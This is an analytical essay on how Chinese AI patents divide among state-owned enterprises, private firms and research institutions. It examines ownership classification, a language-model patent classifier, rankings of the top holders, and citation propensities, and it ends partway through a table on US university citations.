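# State-Owned and Private Enterprises in Chinese AI Innovation

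## What counts as a state-owned, a private and a research body in Chinese AI?

Three kinds of organisation develop artificial intelligence (AI) in China: private firms, such as the internet companies Tencent and Baidu; state-owned enterprises (SOEs), such as the electricity company State Grid; and universities and research institutes, most of them public. How much each contributes is an open question, partly because SOEs have a poor record in the rest of the economy. Allen, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Centralization or Decentralization?* that studies have repeatedly found SOEs less productive than other firms and less efficient in how they invest. If AI follows that pattern, SOEs' patents may be worth little, however many there are. But AI may not follow it, and private firms could also adopt techniques developed at a grid company or a university laboratory.

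How private the private firms are is also disputed. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) reports that the companies the science ministry named "AI National Champions" are mostly private, and that where the state holds shares in AI firms, it is typically a minority shareholder. Cheng and Lim therefore think it too simple to treat Chinese AI as a project that the government runs from the top, as many foreign accounts do.

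Much of the evidence on ownership comes from patents. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise AI patents and found 651,630 that China granted between 2010 and 2023. They sorted the Chinese owners into research institutions, privately owned enterprises (POEs) and state-owned enterprises (SOEs). Any conclusion about the three groups depends on this classification, and several of the largest Chinese technology firms could reasonably be classified differently.

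### The owners

A state-owned enterprise (SOE) is a firm whose controlling owner is a government body, directly or through a chain of companies. If that body belongs to the central government, the firm is a central SOE. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as owner of most big industrial central SOEs, including State Grid and China Telecom, on behalf of the State Council, China's cabinet.

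*The Anatomy of SOE in China* (Brandt, Dai and Zhang, 2024) calls SASAC, which was created in 2003, the "nominal ultimate owner" of these firms. SASAC can create new groups and merge existing ones, and it has often done so. The number of groups fell from 186 in 2003 to 97 in 2019, mostly because stronger groups took over weaker ones. But "nominal" is a fair description, because SASAC cannot easily monitor what managers do from day to day, and the most senior managers are seeking promotion to higher government posts. The average group had 468 subsidiaries in 2019, so "State Grid" or "China Telecom" on a list of patent owners can stand for many companies.

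SASAC does not oversee every central SOE. Brandt and his co-authors count 23 groups under the Ministry of Finance, all in finance or in leasing and business services, and 144 under the State Council itself, most of them small publishers and other cultural bodies.

Local SOEs belong to provincial or city governments, which generally have their own versions of SASAC. Some are among the world's largest companies. In 2020, the Fortune Global 500 included 32 provincial SOEs and 48 central ones.

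A private firm is controlled by founders, employees, venture investors, foreigners or other owners that are not government bodies. It still counts as private if a state fund holds a minority stake or a special share.

Universities and research institutes need their own category because methods that classify organizations by share ownership don't work for them. A public university such as Tsinghua has no shareholders, and a ministry or a provincial government oversees and funds it. Patent studies therefore count research institutions separately from enterprises, and the term "state sector" covers both SOEs and research institutions.

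The distinction between institutes and SOEs is not always clear, because large SOE groups contain institutes. China State Shipbuilding, for example, has a ship design institute among its direct subsidiaries. SOEs also acquire institutes, as China National Pharmaceutical Group did in 2010 with the Shanghai Institute of Pharmaceutical Industry. The institute's scientists may well have continued the same work, but anyone classifying research by ownership would credit it to an enterprise from then on.

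### What a patent record contains

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how the invention works. The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA) handles three types. In an average year, about 40% of applications are for invention patents, 40% for utility models and 20% for designs, according to *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024). Researchers usually analyze only the invention patents, which they regard as the most innovative. These correspond to US utility patents, while the Chinese utility model is a lesser right.

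A patent's assignee is the person or organisation that owns it. When Baidu patents an engineer's invention, the engineer is the inventor and Baidu is the assignee.

CNIPA's examiners may reject a patent application, the applicant may withdraw it, or it may never reach examination. If the application succeeds, CNIPA grants a patent, which lapses if the owner stops paying renewal fees. Boeing and colleagues count applications, of which there were 7.1 million for invention patents between 2015 and 2019. Fang and colleagues count grants, starting from 5.4 million between 2010 and 2023. This difference affects comparisons of the two studies, because application counts include many filings that later fail, while grant counts leave these out but register new activity some years later.

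A citation is an entry in one patent's record that lists an earlier patent as relevant background. The citations in a patent's own record are its backward citations, and those it later receives from other patents are its forward citations. Economists use citations to trace who learned from whom, but the method is imperfect. Examiners add citations as well as applicants, and both vary in how readily they cite for reasons unrelated to the invention. Firms with a common owner, for instance, may cite each other simply because they know each other's work. In China, backward citations are visible only on granted patents, so a recent patent can appear to be rarely cited only because the later applications that cite it are still pending.

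### From a name to an owner

A Chinese patent record gives the applicant's name and address but little else about the applicant, so researchers have to work out who the owner is. Boeing and colleagues publish the rules they use, which makes their procedure a good guide to how this is done.

The classification starts with the main applicant's address. If it is outside China, the patent counts as overseas and is not classified further. Otherwise, the applicant's name is searched for certain characters in a fixed order. A name that includes the word for "company" or "group" makes the applicant an enterprise. The next tests are for universities, then institutes, and so on down to names of three characters or fewer, which are taken to be people. The order matters because the Institute of Microbiology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, has the characters for "college" in its Chinese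 name and would be classed as a university if the test for institutes did not come before the search for those characters.

Boeing and colleagues then look up each enterprise in China's business registry to determine its ownership. In 2019 the registry listed about 44 million firms, including closed ones, with their shareholders and the capital each shareholder had paid in. They find an owner for about 88% of enterprise patents this way. They end up with eight types: privately invested enterprises, SOEs, foreign-invested enterprises, universities, research institutes, individuals, other domestic bodies and overseas applicants.

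The missing 12% could bias the results, because firms that are hard to match may well be unusual in other ways too. Sorting by name can also give a different result from sorting by owner. If China State Shipbuilding's design institute files under a name that contains the characters for "design institute" but not those for "company", its patents count as a research institute's, even though an SOE owns all or nearly all of it. When a company and a university apply for a patent together, the name test yields only "mixed".

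A firm's label in the registry is not a reliable guide to who owns it. Under the registration rules that Hubbard (2016) describes, a "state-owned enterprise" (SOE) is a body that the state owns entirely and that has not become a corporation. This definition excludes a modern SOE with a board and a stock market listing, even if the government controls it firmly. Some firms also never changed their labels after the state sold them, and some owners have reasons to conceal their ownership with a misleading label.

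Allen and colleagues therefore classify firms by who owns their shares instead of by their label. They start from the "root" firms that central, provincial and city governments own directly. They find every firm in which a root holds at least a given share, then every firm in which those firms hold at least that share, and continue layer by layer until they find no new firms. They run this search five times, with minimum shares of 100%, 50%, 30%, 10% and anything above zero. Fang and colleagues took their owner types from the same registry and cite this work as their model.

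The registry labels often don't match the traced shares. In 2017 the registry labelled 391,490 firms as state-owned, while tracing with a 30% minimum state share identified 628,544. Only 167,544 firms were on both lists. More than half of the labelled firms had too little state capital to pass the 30% test, and about 461,000 firms that passed had some other label. A study that relied on the labels would have misclassified firms in both directions, with no way to know beforehand which way the net error ran.

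### Control and equity

After tracing a firm's ownership, a researcher still has to choose what to measure. Suppose a provincial government owns 60% of a holding company that owns 51% of an AI firm.

The AI firm counts as state-owned if it is classified by who controls it, because the government can outvote all other shareholders in the holding company, which can in turn outvote all other shareholders in the AI firm.

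Followed by equity, one multiplies the stakes along the chain:

0.60 × 0.51 = 0.306

The state's share of the firm is 30.6%. Private investors own the other 69.4%, counting those who hold the remaining 40% of the holding company, and by the ordinary majority standard the firm is private. (If the state reached the firm through several chains, one would work out the product for each and add them up.)

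Both answers are valid. Control is the better measure of who can appoint the board and set the research agenda, while equity is the better measure of whose capital is at risk and who collects the profits. The gap between control and equity widens as ownership chains lengthen. If each owner holds 51% of the next firm, after five links the owner at the top controls the firm at the bottom but holds only 3.5% of its equity. Chinese chains are long, averaging 5.5 tiers in the SASAC groups in 2019, but few dilute equity this much, because the parent often owns its direct subsidiaries outright.

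Sources also differ on how large a stake gives the state control. Allen and colleagues cite an official rule under which the state has absolute control if it owns at least 50% of the equity, and relative control if it owns between 30% and 50% and is the largest shareholder. They attribute the rule to SASAC in 1994, but SASAC was not founded until 2003, so another body must have written it. Brandt and colleagues start with the largest shareholder at each tier, but add that control always means a direct majority.

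The definition of "state-owned" affects both the number of firms counted and whether the state's role appears to have grown or shrunk. SCCEI's *Reassessing the Role of State Ownership in China's Economy*, a Stanford University centre's summary of the same research, reports that about 363,000 firms were wholly state-owned, 629,000 met a 30% threshold for state ownership, and nearly 867,000 had some state capital. Among firms with shareholding ties to other firms, those with any state capital held 61% of all capital in 1999 and 85% in 2017, while the share held by wholly state-owned firms fell from 40% to 25%.

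### Hard cases

Most assignees are easy to classify. State Grid is a central SOE and Tsinghua is a university under any rule. A few large technology firms are harder, and they deserve individual attention because a handful of assignees hold so many of the patents.

Huawei describes itself as a private company owned entirely by 169,054 current employees and retired beneficiaries. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, held nearly 0.59% at the end of 2025. A trade union body holds the employees' shares on their behalf, so the ownership chain ends at an organisation that is not a person, a company or a government office. The independence of Chinese trade unions is debatable, but no government body appears as a shareholder at any point, so Huawei is private by both control and equity. Fang and colleagues and Cheng and Lim both treat it as private. The classification matters because Huawei ranks third among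 all holders of Chinese AI patents in Fang and colleagues' ranking, one place above State Grid.

Whether Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras and the software that analyses their images, counts as state-owned depends on the ownership threshold. Its largest shareholder, a subsidiary of the central SOE China Electronics Technology Group, has long held more than a third of the shares but less than half. That is relative control in the official sense, so Hikvision is an SOE under a 30% rule but private under a strict majority rule.

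iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, shows why the 30% floor is there at all. China Mobile, another central SOE, agreed in 2012 to buy 15% of it and became the largest single shareholder, but the founder, Liu Qingfeng, kept control together with allied shareholders. A rule that simply looked for the largest shareholder, with no minimum, would have turned iFlytek into a branch of China Mobile. With either a 30% or a 50% minimum it is private, which is also how Cheng and Lim class it.

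Firms that grow out of public laboratories raise a different problem. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, came out of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its founder, Chen Tianshi, has the largest stake and the institute's asset-management company has a smaller one, so Cambricon is a private firm. But patents that the institute filed before Cambricon existed stay with the institute unless it transfers them. If Cambricon's engineers cite their own earlier work there, the citation counts as a private firm drawing on public research. That is accurate for the institutions, but it obscures the fact that the same people did the work at both.

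| | Majority at every link | Largest shareholder with at least 30% | Any state stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% and 51% example | State-owned | State-owned | State-owned |
| Huawei | Private | Private | Private |
| Hikvision | Private | State-owned | State-owned |
| iFlytek | Private | Private | State-owned |
| Cambricon | Private | Private | State-owned |

Reclassifying one large firm as state-owned or private changes each group's patent count and average quality, as well as the meaning of citations. Hikvision reported 12,981 granted patents worldwide at the end of 2025, of which 57%, or roughly 7,400, were invention patents. These cover all its technology, not only AI, but whichever group includes Hikvision also gains a company that spends over a tenth of its revenue on research. If a private start-up cites a Hikvision patent, this counts as private industry learning from the state sector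 under a 30% rule, but as one private firm learning from another under a majority rule.

Fang and colleagues give no threshold for state ownership in the main text of their paper. Their results for Huawei, State Grid and the universities do not depend on one. For Hikvision, and for any other firm in which the state holds between 30% and 50%, a reader cannot tell whether they count the patents as state or private.

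The three owner types also leave out foreign companies, although Microsoft and Samsung rank among the top ten assignees in some fields of Chinese AI patenting. If the test is only whether a government controls the owner, such firms should count as POEs, but "private" then includes some inventions that are not Chinese. Boeing and colleagues avoid this by keeping foreign-invested and overseas applicants separate, but a strict reading of the registry could then classify some of China's best-known private firms as foreign. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba have parent companies in the Cayman Islands, and the shareholding chains of many of their mainland subsidiaries lead there.

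Some legal scholars would say that classifying companies by ownership addresses the wrong question. In *Beyond Ownership*, Milhaupt and Zheng (2014) accuse the literature of an "ownership bias" and argue that a sharp line between SOEs and private firms misreads the institutions in which all large Chinese companies develop and operate. They have a point about influence, since a private company that depends on police contracts may heed officials more closely than a distant subsidiary of a SASAC group does. But researchers can look up ownership for hundreds of thousands of assignees, and no comparable registry exists for influence.

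## Who holds China's AI patents?

Tencent and Baidu hold the most Chinese AI patents, followed by Huawei and State Grid, and universities hold five of the other six places in the top ten. This ranking comes from a dataset by Fang and colleagues, which also supplies most of the evidence on how the owner types differ, so both the ranking and that evidence depend heavily on how they built the dataset.

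By one count, about 12% of the invention patents that China's patent office (CNIPA) granted from 2010 to 2023 are AI patents, 651,630 in all. Most of these are recent. AI's share of Chinese grants rose from 3% in 2014 to 20.5% in 2023. In 2023 CNIPA granted 183,302 AI patents, 3.8 times the 48,197 granted by the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Its lead in patents of all kinds was similar that year, at 3.9 times. CNIPA has granted more AI patents per year than the USPTO only since 2020, and the two offices' totals for 2010 to 2023 are almost equal, with 659,504 from the USPTO.

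### How the classifier works

Neither patent office marks which patents are about AI. USPTO researchers had labelled some US patents by hand as AI or non-AI in each of eight subfields. Fang and colleagues used these labels, about 12,000 in all, to train their own classifier.

They started from PatentSBERTa, a language model with 109 million parameters that other researchers had trained on patent texts. It converts a patent's abstract and claims into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. They added a small neural network that uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the patent belongs to a given subfield, such as speech recognition. They trained the two together on 80% of the labelled patents for that subfield, a step known as fine-tuning, and tested them on the other 20%. Repeating this for each subfield gave them eight classifiers, which they ran on every patent in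 the US and Chinese collections.

They dropped one of the eight classifiers, evolutionary computation, because it had only 26 positive examples to train on and missed all six positive examples in its test. The remaining seven cover machine learning, natural language processing (software that handles human language), speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and hardware. A patent counts as AI if at least one classifier accepts it. About half of the Chinese AI patents belong to two or more subfields.

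These categories are broader than the everyday meaning of "AI". The sample patent for planning and control covers a computer processor that uses fuzzy logic to adjust its own cooling, and the one for hardware covers a digital filter that cleans up a signal.

### How many of the patents are really about AI?

Two figures summarise the test results. Precision, the share of patents flagged as AI that really are AI, was 97.0%. Recall, the share of real AI patents that the classifiers found, was 91.3%. The USPTO's own earlier model managed 40.5% and 37.5%. (The 91.3% includes the six evolutionary computation patents that the dropped classifier missed. For the seven subfields in use, recall works out at 92.4%.)

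But precision depends on how common AI patents are in the collection being searched. The test sets for the seven subfields held 2,433 patents, of which 486, or 20%, were AI. From the published scores one can work out that the classifiers found 449 of the 486 and wrongly flagged 14 of the 1,947 others, an error rate of 0.72%. If *s* is the true share of AI patents in a collection, then:

precision = 0.924*s* / (0.924*s* + 0.0072(1 − *s*))

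As *s* falls, there are fewer real AI patents to find and more non-AI patents to flag by mistake.

| True share of AI patents | Precision |
|---|---|
| 20% | 97% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 1% | 56% |

Each classifier looks for only one subfield, so the accuracy of its flags depends on that subfield's share of all patents, which is well below 20%. The vision classifier has the worst error rate, wrongly flagging 5 of 203 non-vision patents. If 5% of Chinese patents were about vision, only 68% of the patents it flagged would actually be on that subject.

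The total count also includes errors, because each of the seven classifiers can mistakenly flag a patent that has nothing to do with AI. If no two classifiers ever wrongly flagged the same patent, their error rates would add up to about 5%, and roughly 250,000 of the 651,630 patents would be mistakes. The 2014 data imply a lower ceiling of about 3%, because the classifiers flagged only 3% of all Chinese patents that year. If that ceiling held in every year, at most about 160,000 of the 651,630 patents would be mistakes, including at most about 27,000 of the 183,302 from 2023. Precision would then be at least 75% for the whole period and at least 85% for 2023. The true figures are probably higher, since many of the patents flagged in 2014 must have been about AI. However, the ceiling could have risen since then if the wording of ordinary patents has become more like that of AI patents.

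All of these scores come from US patents. Fang and colleagues had no hand-labelled set of Chinese patents to test on, so they checked the Chinese results indirectly. They ran the same model on both collections, using English versions of the Chinese abstracts and claims. They then compared citations to US patents, adjusting for the number of AI and non-AI patents available to cite. In every subfield, Chinese patents flagged as AI had stronger citation links to US AI patents than other Chinese patents did, and in language processing, machine learning and speech the links were several times as strong. They also compared vocabulary, giving little weight to words that are common in US non-AI patents. The Chinese AI patents again resembled US AI patents more closely than other Chinese patents did.

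These checks make it very likely that the model recognises AI in Chinese patents, but they can't confirm the 97% figure. They compare averages over large groups, and a group with a quarter of its patents misclassified would probably pass too.

### The largest holders

The overall top ten, in order, are Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, State Grid, Zhejiang University, Tsinghua University, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu, Beihang University in Beijing, Xidian University in Xi'an, and Alibaba. That makes four private companies, one SOE and five universities. The mix varies a good deal by subfield:

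| Subfield | Private Chinese firms in top ten | SOEs | Universities | Foreign firms | State Grid's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Planning and control | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Knowledge processing | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Machine learning | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Hardware | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Vision | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Speech | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Language processing | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |

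(The speech row counts the telecoms company ZTE as private. The language row does the same for a firm listed only as "Adv. New", presumably Advanced New Technologies, which holds patents for Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group.)

Tencent and Baidu hold the top two places in all seven subfields. Private firms are strongest in language and speech, where Huawei, Alibaba, the insurer Ping An and foreign companies such as Microsoft hold most of the other high places. Tsinghua, in tenth place, is the only university in the language list. Universities do best in machine learning, where they hold third to sixth place, and in hardware, where they hold third to seventh.

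State Grid ranks third in planning and control, its best subfield. This fits its business of keeping a power network in balance, but the ranking also benefits from the breadth of the category, which includes control systems that many engineers would not call AI.

State Grid is also the only SOE on any of these lists. Fang and colleagues describe state-owned enterprises, in the plural, as prominent in Chinese AI patenting. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of their paper, names hardware, planning and vision as subfields where SOEs and universities rank high, but no SOE is in the top ten for vision. Other SOEs may well hold many patents between them, but the rankings can't show this. They are much better evidence of the universities' prominence, since several appear in almost every subfield. No university appears on the corresponding US lists.

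Since the rankings give names without numbers, one has to look elsewhere for the size of the gaps. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of Europe's position in AI, matched a smaller collection of AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 to the organisations that applied for them. These are its figures for the largest Chinese applicants:

| Applicant | AI patents |
|---|---|
| Baidu (two companies) | 6,312 |
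| Tencent | 4,580 |
| Zhejiang University | 2,725 |
| UESTC | 2,672 |
| Ping An Technology | 2,177 |
| Tsinghua University | 2,121 |
| State Grid | 2,075 |
| Xidian University | 2,068 |
| Beihang University | 1,887 |
| South China University of Technology | 1,845 |
| Huawei | 1,792 |

Most of the names are the same in both studies, which is reassuring because the studies identify AI so differently. The six universities in the top ten together hold slightly more patents (13,318) than the three private companies (13,069). The big difference is Huawei, which drops from third to eleventh and falls behind State Grid. A broad classifier may count many of Huawei's communications patents as AI. Huawei also files through several subsidiaries, and *Owning the Intelligence* lists applicants as separate legal entities. It lists Baidu as two companies, each with fewer patents than Tencent. Baidu comes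 first only when their patents are added together, as in the table.

The same problem affects State Grid, whose provincial companies and research institutes can apply for patents in their own names. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) searches applicant names for characters that identify a group and its subsidiaries. It finds more than 100,000 invention patents for State Grid in all technologies, compared with about 81,000 for Huawei. The search has to include Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon separately because its name shares no characters with Huawei's. The two characters that identify State Grid can also match unrelated names that begin with the word for "China". Fang and colleagues don't describe how they grouped subsidiaries, and their choice could raise or lower State Grid in their ranking.

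### Companies, universities and individuals

The top ten are only a small part of the total. For all applicants, the best available breakdown is by Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, who studied why some Chinese companies gain more from AI than others:

| Applicant type | Share of AI patent applications |
|---|---|
| Enterprises | 70.65% |
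| Research institutions | 21.94% |
| Individuals | 6.08% |
| Government agencies | 1.33% |

These percentages are based on the average number of AI patent applications per technology code that each type of applicant files in a year. Zeng and colleagues put this at 148 for enterprises, 46 for research institutions, 13 for individuals and 3 for government agencies. Patent offices give each patent one or more codes, so a patent with four codes counts four times. If universities' patents tend to carry more or fewer codes than companies' patents, the percentages overstate or understate the universities' share accordingly. The figures cover applications, not grants.

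Still, a share of roughly a fifth for research institutions fits the other evidence. *Owning the Intelligence* reports that educational institutions hold 18.3% of AI patents worldwide, although they make up less than 3% of applicants. Their share in Europe is below 3%, so universities elsewhere must account for nearly all of the worldwide share, and Chinese universities dominate the list of leading universities.

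Companies account for a larger share of China's AI patents than of its AI research papers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics, industry produced 18% of China's AI papers in 2024, while academia produced 55% and government institutions 25%.

The breakdown by applicant type does not separate SOEs from POEs, since "enterprises" covers State Grid as well as Tencent. Fang and colleagues must have calculated each group's share of patents, because their citation measure divides by it, but they do not publish the shares. Readers can't recover them from the published results, which are rescaled to add up to one. None of the other AI counts discussed here separates the two kinds of enterprise either, and Boeing and colleagues, who do separate them, cover all technologies together. It is fairly well established that companies file about 70% of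 China's AI patent applications, but how much of that 70% comes from SOEs is unknown. State Grid, the highest-ranked SOE, holds just under 1% of the Chinese patents in *Owning the Intelligence*.

### Concentration and geography

China's AI patents are spread across many owners. *Owning the Intelligence* attributes about 13% of the country's 220,463 AI patents to the ten largest Chinese applicants, counting Baidu's two companies as one.

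Fang and colleagues find that the share of each year's AI patents going to the ten largest owners has fallen, while the share going to the top 1% of owners has risen. Both can happen because the number of owners has grown. With 1,000 owners, the top 1% is ten organisations, but with 20,000 it is 200. The United States shows the same pattern, with the top 1%'s share peaking at just over 50% in the mid-2010s.

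The paper's claim that the rising share of the top 1% of owners shows "winner-take-most" dynamics in both countries seems too strong for China. When thousands of small owners with one or two patents enter, the top 1% includes more organisations, so its share can rise without any leading company pulling further ahead. The best argument for the claim is that patents outside AI show no such divergence, so something about AI probably does favour large owners. But this group of large owners is growing, and in China it includes many universities.

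AI patenting in China is geographically concentrated but spreading. Fang and colleagues identified the ten cities with the most AI patents in 2000–2004 and tracked the share of new AI patents that came from anywhere else. That share rose from about 13% to about 26% by 2023, so the ten early cities still account for roughly three quarters. In the United States, the share from outside the ten early centres rose from 28% in 1981 to 48% in 2010 and has hardly changed since. In both countries, AI patenting is less widely spread than patenting in other technologies.

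Much of the newer Chinese activity is in inland provincial capitals. The paper calls this consistent with state efforts to spread research across the country. That may be so, but the paper doesn't test the idea, and the pattern would also be consistent with companies moving to where engineers are cheaper or with inland universities filing more patents.

### Why other counts differ

Published figures for China's AI patents range from about 13,000 to about 2 million. Part of the gap comes from the different periods they cover, but figures for similar periods also differ widely. *Owning the Intelligence* uses data from the Stanford AI Index and reports 220,463 patents for China from 2010 to 2023, about a third of Fang and colleagues' total. The latest Stanford AI Index reports 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, of which 74.2%, or about 97,000, were Chinese. That is a little over half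 of Fang and colleagues' count for China in 2023.

| Source | What it counts | How it identifies AI | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Applications up to 2024 | Official list of technology codes | About 2 million |
| Fang and colleagues | CNIPA grants, 2010–2023 | Language model | 651,630 |
| *Owning the Intelligence* | Grants to applicants in China, 2010–2023 | Keywords and technology codes | 220,463 |
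| Stanford HAI | Grants in 2024 | AI Index method | About 98,000 |

The definition of AI probably matters most. The AI Index data in *Owning the Intelligence* come from a search for keywords and technology codes, which is likely to miss patents that describe AI methods in other words. A language model can identify such patents, but it also includes more borderline cases, like the self-cooling processor. The definition also affects the comparison between countries. China has 2.7 times as many patents as the United States in *Owning the Intelligence*, but the two are level in Fang and colleagues' totals for 2010–2023. Some of that difference arises because Fang and colleagues count by patent office, so a Samsung patent from the USPTO adds to the US total, while *Owning the Intelligence* counts by the applicant's country.

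Counting applications instead of grants raises the total considerably. CNIPA examines an application only if the applicant requests it and pays 2,500 yuan, compared with 900 yuan to file (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2024, *Creating the China Patent Dataset*). Many applicants never request examination, and some may have had no reason to, since local governments and companies have often set targets for patent applications. Zeng and colleagues' count of 2 million almost certainly includes utility models too, because they started from more than 50 million applications, while Lerner and colleagues found only 13.7 million applications for invention patents up to late 2021.

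Duplicates are another source of error. CNIPA publishes an application and later publishes the granted patent, sometimes under a different number. The European Patent Office's database, PATSTAT, had 18.5 million entries for those 13.7 million applications, so counting entries would overstate the total by about a third.

PATSTAT, which the AI Index relies on, can also undercount Chinese patents. The European officials who run it told Lerner and colleagues that they weren't sure how complete its Chinese data were. New patents also take a long time to appear. In the version that Lerner and colleagues used in June 2023, the most recent Chinese grant was from December 2021.

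The smallest figure comes from *Quality vs. quantity* (Buntz, 2024), a trade magazine article that reports 12,945 Chinese and 8,609 US patents for the first ten months of 2024. It identifies AI patents by technology codes alone and counts only patents held by about 930 organisations, 523 of them Chinese.

Some official statistics count inventions instead of patents. Patents filed in several countries for the same invention form a family. NCSES's *Priority patent families granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy* (2026), a US government series, counts each family once and assigns it to the country where the inventors live. This removes much of the advantage that companies like Huawei and Tencent gain by filing abroad. It doesn't change the counts for State Grid or the state-owned bank ICBC, which, according to Buntz, file only in China. A ranking based on patents in foreign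 offices would omit both.

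## Do private firms, state firms and research institutions build on one another's inventions?

They do, but each group is most likely to build on its own members' inventions. After adjusting for how many patents each group owns, Chinese private firms cite state firms' AI patents about two-thirds as often as those of other private firms, and research institutions' patents less than half as often.

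These figures come from Fang and colleagues, who go further and conclude from them that private firms are more likely to build on inventions from the state sector than on those of other private firms. But they reach that conclusion by adding up numbers that can't be added in that way.

The paper set out to test a common criticism of China's patent boom, that universities and SOEs file patents to collect subsidies and meet official targets, so many of the patents have little technical value. The argument is that private firms have to make a profit, so if their patents keep citing inventions from universities and SOEs, their engineers must find those inventions useful.

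### Measuring citation propensity

Counting citations isn't enough, because a group that owns most of the patents will receive most of the citations even if nobody prefers it. The measure therefore compares a group's share of citations with its share of patents. When group *i* cites group *j*:

r(i, j) = (share of *i*'s citations that go to *j*) / (share of all patents that *j* owns)

A ratio of 1 means that *i* cites *j* exactly in proportion to its size. The next step is to divide each ratio by the sum of *i*'s ratios for all three groups:

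p(i, j) = r(i, j) / [r(i, 1) + r(i, 2) + r(i, 3)]

The result, p, is the citation propensity. Here is an invented example for the citations that private firms make:

| Cited group | Share of patents | Share of private firms' citations | Ratio | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutions | 30% | 21% | 0.7 | 0.269 |
| Private firms | 60% | 72% | 1.2 | 0.462 |
| SOEs | 10% | 7% | 0.7 | 0.269 |

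Private firms own 60% of the patents in this example but receive 72% of the citations, so private firms favour patents owned by private firms. If they had no preference, all three ratios would be 1 and all three propensities would be 0.333.

The propensities in each row add up to one. The last column alone is enough to work out that private firms cite each other 1.7 times as readily as they cite SOEs (0.462 / 0.269), but not to recover the ratios themselves. Because each row has its own scale, figures can safely be compared along a row but not down a column.

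### The Chinese figures

These are the propensities for China:

| Citing group | Type of patent | To research institutions | To POEs | To SOEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutions | AI | 0.596 | 0.171 | 0.233 |
| POEs | AI | 0.212 | 0.467 | 0.321 |
| SOEs | AI | 0.229 | 0.274 | 0.497 |
| Research institutions | Non-AI | 0.639 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| POEs | Non-AI | 0.207 | 0.506 | 0.287 |
| SOEs | Non-AI | 0.209 | 0.215 | 0.576 |

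All three groups favour their own group's patents, but less so in AI than in other technologies. The difference is largest for SOEs, which cite their own group's patents 2.7 times as readily as private firms' patents outside AI, but only 1.8 times as readily in AI. This is consistent with private companies such as Tencent and Baidu having led in AI, so that an SOE entering the field has more to learn from them than it would in, say, power transmission.

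Research institutions cite SOEs more readily than they cite private firms, but SOEs cite private firms more readily than they cite research institutions, so the state sector does not consistently favor its own inventions.

Research institutions also come last among the groups that each kind of enterprise cites. This weakens the case that universities are the main upstream source of ideas for Chinese industry. Stanford SCCEI makes that claim about universities and SOEs together, and these figures support it much more strongly for SOEs. Few university patents reach the market either, according to Dan Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group (Fortune, 2026). Commercialising a patent is different from citing it, though, and a firm can learn from a university's patent without paying for it.

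### Do private firms prefer the state sector's patents?

The argument that they do takes the private firms' row and adds the scores for research institutions and SOEs:

0.212 + 0.321 = 0.533

Fang and colleagues conclude that private firms are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on those of other private firms, based on scores of 0.533 for the state sector and 0.467 for other private firms. Stanford SCCEI repeats the comparison in its summary of the paper, but Fang and colleagues leave it out of their own shorter summary, published in June 2026.

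The sum is misleading because it covers two of the three groups. If private firms cited every group in proportion to its size, each would score 0.333 and the two state groups would total 0.667, which is higher than the actual figure of 0.533. The invented example above has the same problem. Its two state groups total 0.538, although they own 40% of the patents and receive only 28% of private firms' citations.

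Changing the number of groups can produce almost any answer this way, even when the citations stay the same. For example, splitting research institutions into two types would give the state sector three scores, which would add up to 0.615 if private firms cited universities and institutes at the same rate. Splitting private firms into large and small ones instead would lower the state sector's total to 0.363.

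A fair comparison treats the state sector as one group from the start. That takes the patent shares, which the paper doesn't give, but limits are easy to find without them. The merged group's ratio is an average of the ratios for research institutions and SOEs, weighted by how many patents each owns, so it must lie somewhere between the two. If research institutions owned nearly all of the state sector's patents, its merged score would be:

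0.212 / (0.212 + 0.467) = 0.312

If SOEs owned nearly all of them, it would be:

0.321 / (0.321 + 0.467) = 0.407

With two groups, the neutral score is 0.5. So private firms favour other private firms' patents over the state sector's by between 1.5 to 1 and 2.2 to 1, whatever the shares are.

The true figure is probably near the lower score, because universities patent much more than SOEs do. Across all technologies, Lerner and colleagues assign about 2.5 million patent publications to universities and about 500,000 to SOEs. With weights of five to one, the merged score would be 0.33. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that universities play a much greater part than SOEs in China's patents in critical technologies.

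The claim may be about raw numbers of citations, with no adjustment for size. If research institutions own a quarter of AI patents, private firms would then cite the state sector more often than each other only if SOEs owned at least 38%, slightly more than private firms. This is very unlikely, because State Grid is the only SOE among the leading holders of AI patents.

The paper is right that private firms draw more on state-owned enterprises (SOEs) in AI than in other fields. In AI, private firms cite SOEs' patents 69% as readily as private ones, compared with 57% in other fields. The test was meant to check whether SOEs' patents are mostly worthless, and this result is decent evidence that they are not.

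### American universities and the "ivory tower"

The paper contrasts China with the United States, where it describes universities as an ivory tower whose patents mostly cite, and receive citations from, other academic patents. The American figures have only two groups, because almost all US enterprises are private:

| Citing group | Type of patent | To research institutions | To enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|
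| Research institutions | AI | 0.898 | 0.102 |
| Enterprises | AI | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Research institutions | Non-AI | 0.904 | 0.096 |
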